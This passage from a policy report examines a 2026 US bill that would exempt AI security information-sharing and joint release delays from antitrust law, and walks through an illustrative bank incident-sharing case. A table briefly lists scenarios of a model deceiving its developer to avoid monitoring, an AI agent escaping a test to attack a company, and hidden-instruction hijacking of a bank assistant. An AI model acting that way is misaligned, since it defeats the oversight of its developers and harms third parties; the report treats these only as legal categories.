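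A company that receives information loses the exemption unless it uses the information for a security purpose and has reasonable controls against other uses. For example, it could restrict the records to its security staff and log who reads them. The sender keeps its exemption even if the recipient breaks this rule, which matters because a sender can't supervise how a rival uses the information.

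The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the company has to prove that it probably acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill allows. A plaintiff who makes a plausible accusation may therefore still get to read the company's messages. The bill would help companies win lawsuits, but it might not spare them the cost of defending against them.

Suppose three developers find that their next models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and agree to hold them back for 60 days. Under the bill, they must first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the risk and the planned limits. They don't need approval, and there is no waiting period. The department must keep the notice from the public, so customers may never learn why the models were delayed.

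The attorney general could ask a court to stop the developers, and could succeed if the developers failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose or if the attorney general showed that the delay was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The House Rules Committee's earlier *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, gave the enforcers more power. Companies also had to notify the FTC, and they lost the exemption if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill dropped that rule, so an honest safety agreement that seriously harmed competition could now survive, provided it didn't also make AI more dangerous.

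Another gap is that the bill's ban on price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, as worded, covers only exchanges of information and assistance, not agreements on delays. A group that used a delay to divide the market would presumably fail the exclusive purpose test, but Congress could easily extend the ban to such agreements. The ban on exchanges is also narrower than the one in the 2015 Act, because it omits customer lists and future competitive plans. Companies can't agree on a delay without discussing future plans, which may explain why the bill leaves those out, but it doesn't explain why customer lists are missing.

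The sponsors' summaries, the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) and the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, focus on Chinese theft of American models. They mention coordinated defensive measures, but neither explains that rivals could agree to postpone a product.

### Which failures the bill would leave out

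The six risks are ones that security officials fear, and everyday AI failures at a bank or hospital rarely resemble them. The table below shows how some of the failures described so far would probably be classified under each text, though no court has interpreted either text as it applies to AI.

| Failure | 2015 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| An update makes a fraud screen miss payments | No | No |
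| A credit model misjudges self-employed applicants | No | No |
| An assistant reveals a patient's diagnosis to a stranger | No | No |
| Criminals hijack a bank's assistant with hidden instructions | Yes | Only if it creates one of the larger risks |
| A Chinese laboratory distils a model through fake accounts | Unclear | Yes, if it significantly threatens national security |
| An AI agent escapes a test and attacks another company | Yes, for traces of the attack | Yes |
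| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | Unlikely | Yes, if it substantially weakens control |

If the banks in the fraud screen example were American, the third risk would be the nearest match, because banks count as critical infrastructure. Four of them lost about €720,000 in total after the supplier released version 4.3, but a loss of this size has no significant effect on security or public safety. The fault also didn't stop anyone from controlling the model, because the banks could return to version 4.2. The thieves used ordinary payments and didn't need unauthorised access to the AI.

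A much larger loss might not qualify either. Latta's June text included impacts on "national economic security", which could have covered a faulty credit model that caused losses across the banking system. The July bill omits those words. A bank could still argue that "security" includes economic security, but its opponent would point out that the sponsors had removed the phrase.

Being outside the exemption doesn't make an exchange illegal. The four banks could still share the technical cause of the fault under ordinary antitrust law, with fairly low risk. But cautious lawyers may treat the six listed risks as the only safe subjects to share information about, and refuse anything else. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence, now missing from the bill, stating that courts should draw no conclusion from an exchange being outside the Act.

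The bill protects companies only from antitrust claims. Unlike the 2015 Act, it offers no defence against lawsuits over privacy or breach of contract. A bank whose supplier forbids it to discuss a model's faults would still need to renegotiate the contract.

A pool that handles both kinds of record could keep a separate channel for the six risks, with its own access list and log. If the pool mixed the records, a member would find it harder to prove that a particular exchange was exclusively for security purposes.

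### Where the bill stands

Senators Schiff and Banks introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. On the same day, Latta introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with eight co-sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to the Judiciary Committee.

Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The idea drew more attention in September, when the leading developers began to talk openly about slowing down. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption, so firms planning a pool shouldn't count on one.

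### How much antitrust law deters sharing

The strongest evidence that antitrust law deters AI companies comes from Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. In testimony quoted by Just Security, he said that members had to take "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it.

Developers have good reasons to share information about distillation. Schiff's office reports that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which an ordinary business customer could match. If developers compared account details, network addresses and scrambled copies of prompts, they might find that the same group controlled accounts at several companies.

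However, Meserole described two different activities. The first is comparing signs of an attack, which involves exchanging technical facts. The second is countering the attack together, in which companies might all refuse the same customers or restrict their new models in the same way. A court could treat this as a boycott or a limit on output. The members' caution therefore follows the law fairly closely, and it is better evidence that antitrust law deters joint action than that it deters incident sharing.

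Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers when speaking off the record. It also quotes a 2024 Institute for Law & AI analysis predicting that in-house lawyers were unlikely to allow significant contact between ordinary staff at rival companies without guidance or a safe harbour. The agreement between the Forum's members partly contradicts that prediction, but it took about a year of legal work, which a startup can't afford.

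The troubles of the 2015 Act provide a rough test of whether legal protection is essential to sharing. If it were, companies should have shared much less once the protection became unreliable. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. The test is weak because the protections were in force for most of that time and established members already trusted each other, but it suggests that legal doubt matters more to newcomers than to firms that already share.

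AIS shows that legal protection alone does little to encourage sharing. Its participants had all the protections of the 2015 Act, yet few of them contributed. An antitrust exemption would remove one reason firms don't share incidents but leave others, including bad publicity, customer lawsuits and the temptation to read other firms' reports without contributing.

Some of the people who say antitrust is the obstacle also want the exemption. Google, a Forum member, supports the bill, and Just Security's article comes from people who advised the bill's sponsors and had developed an earlier proposal. They may well be right about antitrust, but nobody has published a count of the warnings that lawyers stopped. The Forum could start one by logging every exchange its members propose and the reason for each refusal. Lawyers would have reason to be cautious even if most of these exchanges were legal,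 because they will be blamed for approving an exchange that ends in court but not for stopping a warning.

### The case for an exemption and the case against

The bill's supporters include Health-ISAC, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 2025, accepts that sharing between rivals can harm competition but thinks the exemption is well crafted to minimise that harm. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". His argument should appeal even to people who doubt that antitrust law is the real obstacle to sharing, because companies that stayed silent after getting an exemption would prove them right.

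Health-ISAC's president, Denise Anderson, expects hospitals as well as AI companies to benefit. The bill would allow this, since any non-federal organisation can take part. But it doesn't require developers to warn anyone, and a group of developers could share warnings only with each other.

Just Security's best argument for allowing joint delays is that some precautions don't work unless everyone takes them. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and two restrict access to trusted customers so that foreign laboratories can't distil their models. The laboratories can still distil the third developer's model. Similarly, a developer that gives the government 90 days to test a model, instead of the voluntary 30, may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Each developer might prefer the longer test if the others agreed to it, but such an agreement could be illegal.

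The Trump administration has been sceptical of a broad exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business by making it harder for others to compete, which is much what Aidan Gomez suspects. But in April the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. These positions are consistent if defence against theft and a general slowdown are treated as separate questions, though the bill combines them.

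Independent experts are also wary of an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its panel how the law should treat AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. The most common answer was that the firms need no exemption but would benefit from guidance, such as prompt business review letters. One expert said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance.

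That flexibility is also the main weakness of guidance, as firms learned when the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines. A deeper problem, raised by one of the experts who preferred guidance, is that the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers arguably prevents agencies and courts from accepting safety as an excuse for less competition. If so, guidance can clarify what companies may tell each other, but it can't legalize an agreement to slow down if it harms competition.

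The poll is limited evidence. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it published the answers without names or the number of respondents. More importantly, the Chamber asked about slowing down, not about sharing incidents, so a respondent who rejected an exemption could still support one for exchanging technical information.

Congress could therefore separate the two halves of the bill. The information-sharing half has a close precedent in the 2015 Act and would be easier to defend if it also barred exchanges of customer lists and future plans. Joint delays carry a much greater risk to competition, and Congress could achieve them instead by requiring every developer to give the government 90 days for testing. No developer would then lose customers by waiting, and none would need an agreement with its rivals. Companies would probably prefer an exemption because they could choose when to use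 it, but that discretion should worry their smaller competitors.

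## Handling one incident from detection to closure

A pool's founders can settle most of the legal questions in advance, so that staff only have to apply the answers when something goes wrong. The invented fraud-screening failure shows how this could work. Sixty banks belong to the utility, and six of them, called A to F, screen payments with the same supplier's model. All times, amounts and counts in this case, and in the examples based on it below, are illustrative.

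The supplier releases version 4.3 on a Wednesday. Banks A, B, D and E install it that day, and each starts losing about €30,000 a day more than usual. Bank C runs the new version alongside 4.2, and bank F hasn't installed it. At 16:00 on Friday, C sends the utility a short near-miss notice, reporting that 4.3 would have let through payments that 4.2 stopped. On Monday B also sends a notice. B knows only that more customers are reporting fraud and doesn't mention the model, and nobody at the utility connects its notice with C's.

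### From the first suspicion to the published lesson

| Time (illustrative) | Person responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:10 | Fraud analyst, bank A | Notices that the system now holds about 120 payments a day for checks, down from 200 |
| 09:30 | Incident manager, bank A | Runs Monday's payments through both versions and finds that 4.2 holds far more |
| 10:15 | Head of fraud, bank A | Returns the bank to version 4.2 |
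| 10:30 | Incident manager, bank A | Decides to share, because the cost and the duration both exceed the pool's thresholds |
| 10:50 | In-house lawyer, bank A | Reviews the one sentence outside the pre-cleared categories and deletes it |
| 11:20 | Incident manager, bank A | Submits the record |
| 11:50 | Duty analyst, utility | Removes A's name, finds the notices from B and C, and phones both banks |
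| 12:40 | Duty analyst, utility | Hears that B got the same result from A's test and is returning to 4.2; files all three records under fault 118 |
| 13:00 | Supplier liaison, utility | Gives the supplier the version, the failure and the test, but not the banks' names |
| 14:40 | Incident engineer, supplier | Reproduces the failure, and asks the utility to wait until there is a fix |
| 15:00 | Head of analysis, utility | Sends the alert |
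| By 18:00 | Head of fraud at each bank | D returns to 4.2, E keeps 4.3 but has staff check more payments, and F postpones the update |
| Wednesday 12:00 | Duty analyst, utility | Confirms that all six banks are protected and sends the exact trigger to their named engineers |
| Day 16 | Release manager, supplier | Releases version 4.4, which each bank tests for itself |
| Day 30 | Duty analyst, utility | Closes the fault and deletes the links between the records and the banks |
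| Day 90 | Editor, utility | Publishes the anonymised lesson |

Bank A's incident manager can decide to share the incident without asking an executive, because the bank gave her that authority when it joined. She doesn't need to know the cause first. The lawyer reviews the record in half an hour, because almost all of it fits categories that lawyers approved months ago. He deletes a sentence saying the bank would use the failure to negotiate a lower price. A compliance officer separately works out whether the bank must notify its supervisor.

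Matching takes some judgement, because a search for "4.3" finds C's notice but not B's. The analyst finds B's by checking the utility's confidential list of members that use the model, then looking for anything odd those members reported in the past week. C's notice is the best evidence of the three, because C ran the same payments through both versions and only the version differed.

Bank A has already called the supplier's help desk, as any customer would. The utility calls to add that two other banks have seen the same thing, which makes it harder to dismiss as one customer's bad data. While the supplier checks, D and E lose about €5,000 to fraud in two hours. That seems a fair price for a chance to catch a mistake before the alert goes out. But waiting nine days for the fix in version 4.4 would cost the two banks another €540,000, at €60,000 a day.

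The supplier worries that criminals will learn of the weakness, so the first alert leaves out the trigger and tells the six banks only how to test for the fault and limit the damage. Other members get a summary without the supplier's name, and any non-member known to use the model gets the urgent warning free. If the fault were a security flaw with no workaround, the liaison would lean more towards coordinated disclosure, as practised by software companies. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* notes that American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies issued best-practice guidance in July 2026, as officials were promoting coordinated disclosure.

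The published lesson names no bank, supplier or country. It advises firms to run a day's cases through both the old and new versions before switching, and to find out why if the new one flags far fewer. If the utility had acted on C's notice on Friday evening, the four banks could have avoided three days of losses, or €360,000. From now on, when a near miss involves a version less than two weeks old, the analyst will ask that model's other users about it the same day.

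### The daily safeguards

The utility could take many of its working rules from existing bodies. FS-ISAC, in addition to the bans on price talk and boycotts described earlier, forbids its staff and committees to recommend that all members adopt a product. Its board reviews any breach and can end a firm's membership without refunding the rest of that year's fee.

Pre-cleared categories save the most time. The utility's antitrust lawyer approves them once and reviews them about every six months. A typical category would be a fault in a released system, described in the standard fields, with harm and exposure given as ranges. A record that fits a category goes straight to the duty analyst. Anything about an unreleased model goes to a lawyer first, and the utility rejects prices and launch dates outright. The lawyer should also read a random sample of the records that skipped review, since people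 get careless with routine forms.

Members should keep the staff who read records apart from those who set prices, sell products or plan releases. Bank D's head of fraud needs the alert, but its purchasing team needs only the result of D's own test. At the supplier, the engineer who takes the liaison's call shouldn't tell the sales team which customers seem unhappy. A credit union where one person both buys and runs the system can't separate the roles, but it can have that person sign the limits on use and log the records they open.

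Those limits should let members use a record to protect their own systems and customers, much as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does, but for few other purposes. FS-ISAC treats unmarked information as TLP:AMBER. It also holds former members to the amber and red restrictions, so a firm can't leave and then pass on what it read.

Meetings need closer control than forms because people talk more freely than they write. Trade associations have dealt with this for decades:

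- CIAB, an American association of insurance brokers, requires its lawyer to approve every agenda in advance.
- Under FSI's *Antitrust Policy*, members of this trade body for financial advice firms must drop a subject at once if its lawyers or staff find that it breaks the rules.
- ISDA's *Member Competition Policy* reminds derivatives traders that competition law also applies at social events around a meeting.

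An antitrust lawyer can attend the monthly call but not every chat between engineers, so someone has to check the logs later. FS-ISAC lets each firm request its own employees' chat messages, but not those of other firms. This seems sensible, because a bank's compliance staff can supervise their colleagues without reading a rival's conversations. Logs can also help a plaintiff if employees discussed something improper, which is a reason to prevent such discussions rather than to stop logging.

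Firms can handle statistics under stricter rules than warnings. The New York Fed's *IACFM Antitrust Guidelines*, written for a committee of investors that advises the bank, allow proprietary information to pass through a Fed staff member, who combines it before anyone else sees it. CIAB discards individual submissions after using them in a report. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI technology, has drafted competition guidelines for its members that AI firms can also use as a template.

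Each firm must decide alone whether to suspend a product, so the alert in the fraud case lists both returning to 4.2 and checking more payments by hand, and doesn't tell members to stop using 4.3. The duty analyst asks each bank separately whether it is protected and doesn't tell the others about that bank's choice. Bank E may have chosen poorly by keeping 4.3, but a utility that pressed it to stop using 4.3 would be organising its members' purchasing.

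### If the incident is an attack

Nobody attacked the AI system in the fraud case. If criminals had hijacked bank A's AI assistant with hidden instructions, the bank could also have told CISA. In January 2025 the agency published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI-related security incidents and vulnerabilities with the government and other companies. It grew out of two 2024 exercises in which officials and companies rehearsed responding to AI security incidents. The playbook includes a checklist of what to send and explains how CISA analyses a report and passes it on.

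An AI utility could copy both the checklist and the rehearsals. A practice run with an invented fault would have shown whether the analyst knew to look for a notice like B's. The playbook is less useful for ordinary AI failures because it deals with cybersecurity.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the legal protection for sharing, so a bank should check that the Act is in force on the day it shares.

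The playbook appears to have no direct successor. The closest newer scheme is Gold Eagle, a group the government launched in July 2026 to coordinate work on software flaws. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the group's tasks as coordinating scans to avoid overlap, confirming the flaws they find, and setting priorities for repairs and the distribution of patches. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in flaws from many industries.

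*Gold Eagle* (Stanciuc, 2026) found the launch "light on how it actually works". Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to repair first. In August an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes as a way to share intelligence on threats involving AI agents. A fraud screen that misjudges payments after an update doesn't fit well in any of these schemes.

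### Four ways it goes wrong

Legal review can take so long that the alert is useless. If bank A's lawyer had kept the record for a week, B, D and E would have lost another €630,000 between them, assuming none of them found the fault alone. The clearest sign that review is too slow is that recipients keep replying that they already knew about the fault. Another is that lawyers are reading records that fit a pre-cleared category, usually because someone was once criticised for a submission and staff have felt unsafe since.

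Discussion of an incident can drift to release plans, often because someone asks when a fix is coming and gets a helpful answer. Signs of this include future dates and prices in the chat log and product managers on the attendee list. It is worse when the engineers move to a private chat, which leaves no log. The only sign then may be that the official channel has gone quiet while the firms still seem to know each other's news.

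Large members may read everything and contribute little. Raw counts don't show this, since a big bank can file more records than a small one and still hold back most of its failures. Suppose the ten largest banks screen 70% of the pool's payments but file 14% of its records. Their share of records divided by their share of payments is 0.2, and a ratio of 1 would mean that they contribute in proportion to their use. They may have better systems, so the utility should first ask whether their staff know how to file. FS-ISAC discourages padding by not counting public news as a submission unless the firm can tie it to events of its own. It also considers how much people share when it chooses members of its regional threat committees, which encourages them to contribute and costs almost nothing.

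A wrong attribution can lose a supplier customers over a fault it didn't cause. If A, B and D all bought device histories from one data vendor, and its feed broke on the day 4.3 came out, their three matching reports would look like strong evidence against the model, even though all three came from the broken feed. C's side-by-side comparison would show whether the version mattered. If other users run the suggested test and can't reproduce the failure, that suggests the attribution was wrong. The utility should then send a correction to everyone who got the alert, with the supplier's reply attached.

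How sure the utility should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose one more day of checking would settle the question. If the alert is right, sending it today saves D and E €60,000. If it is wrong, the banks waste time and the supplier suffers, at a total cost of C. With a probability p that the alert is right, sending it today is better if

p × 60,000 > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(60,000 + C)

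If only the six users learn the supplier's name and C is €20,000, the utility needs to be 25% sure. If the name reaches all sixty banks and the supplier loses a €540,000 contract, it needs to be 90% sure. Restricting who sees the name therefore lets the utility warn the affected banks sooner.

### Measuring whether it works

| Measure | Calculation | Illustrative year | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
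| Time to alert | Median time from the first record of a fault to the alert | 9 hours | Staff can shorten it by skipping checks |
| Members contributing | Members that filed a useful record or test result, divided by all members | 39 of 60 (65%) | One minor record counts as much as twenty serious ones |
| Repeat failures prevented | Members that found the fault after an alert and removed it before it did harm | 14 | Some would have found it anyway |
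| False alarms | Alerts that the utility withdrew or corrected, divided by all alerts | 4 of 40 (10%) | A rate of zero may mean that staff wait too long |

The time to alert depends heavily on the starting point. In the fraud case, the utility issued its alert 3 hours and 40 minutes after bank A's submission, but 95 hours after C's notice on Friday. The 95-hour figure is the one to publish, because the shorter one hides the utility's biggest mistake.

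Prevented failures are the hardest to count. The alert clearly helped bank F, which would otherwise have installed 4.3. If F had taken six days to notice the fault, as A did, it would have lost €180,000, but F's staff might have noticed sooner. D and E had already lost money, so the alert only shortened their failures, and the utility should count those separately. For lessons that aren't urgent, the utility could get better evidence by sending them to a randomly chosen half of the members a month early and comparing how often the fault occurs in each half. With sixty members and rare faults, it would probably take several years to learn much. Members would also have to agree to the delay in advance.

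The number of incidents on file is a poor measure of safety, and a rise can be a good sign if members are reporting a larger share of their failures. Suppose members have 1,000 failures in the first year and report 10% of them, so the utility receives 100 records. The next year they have 800 failures but report 20%, so it receives 160. Records have risen by 60% even though failures have fallen by 20%. Similarly, monthly reports to NASA's aviation system have grown about 22-fold since its early days, but nobody takes this as evidence that flying has become 22 times as dangerous.

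The utility can't observe the true number of failures, but it can look for signs of whether a rise in reports comes from better reporting or from a real deterioration. Better reporting tends to bring in reports from more members, more near misses and minor faults, and more incidents that firms' own monitors caught before a customer complained. A real deterioration should also show up in the severe incidents that banks must report to their supervisors, because those reports depend much less on willingness to share. If severe incidents per million payments are rising too, the deterioration is probably real.
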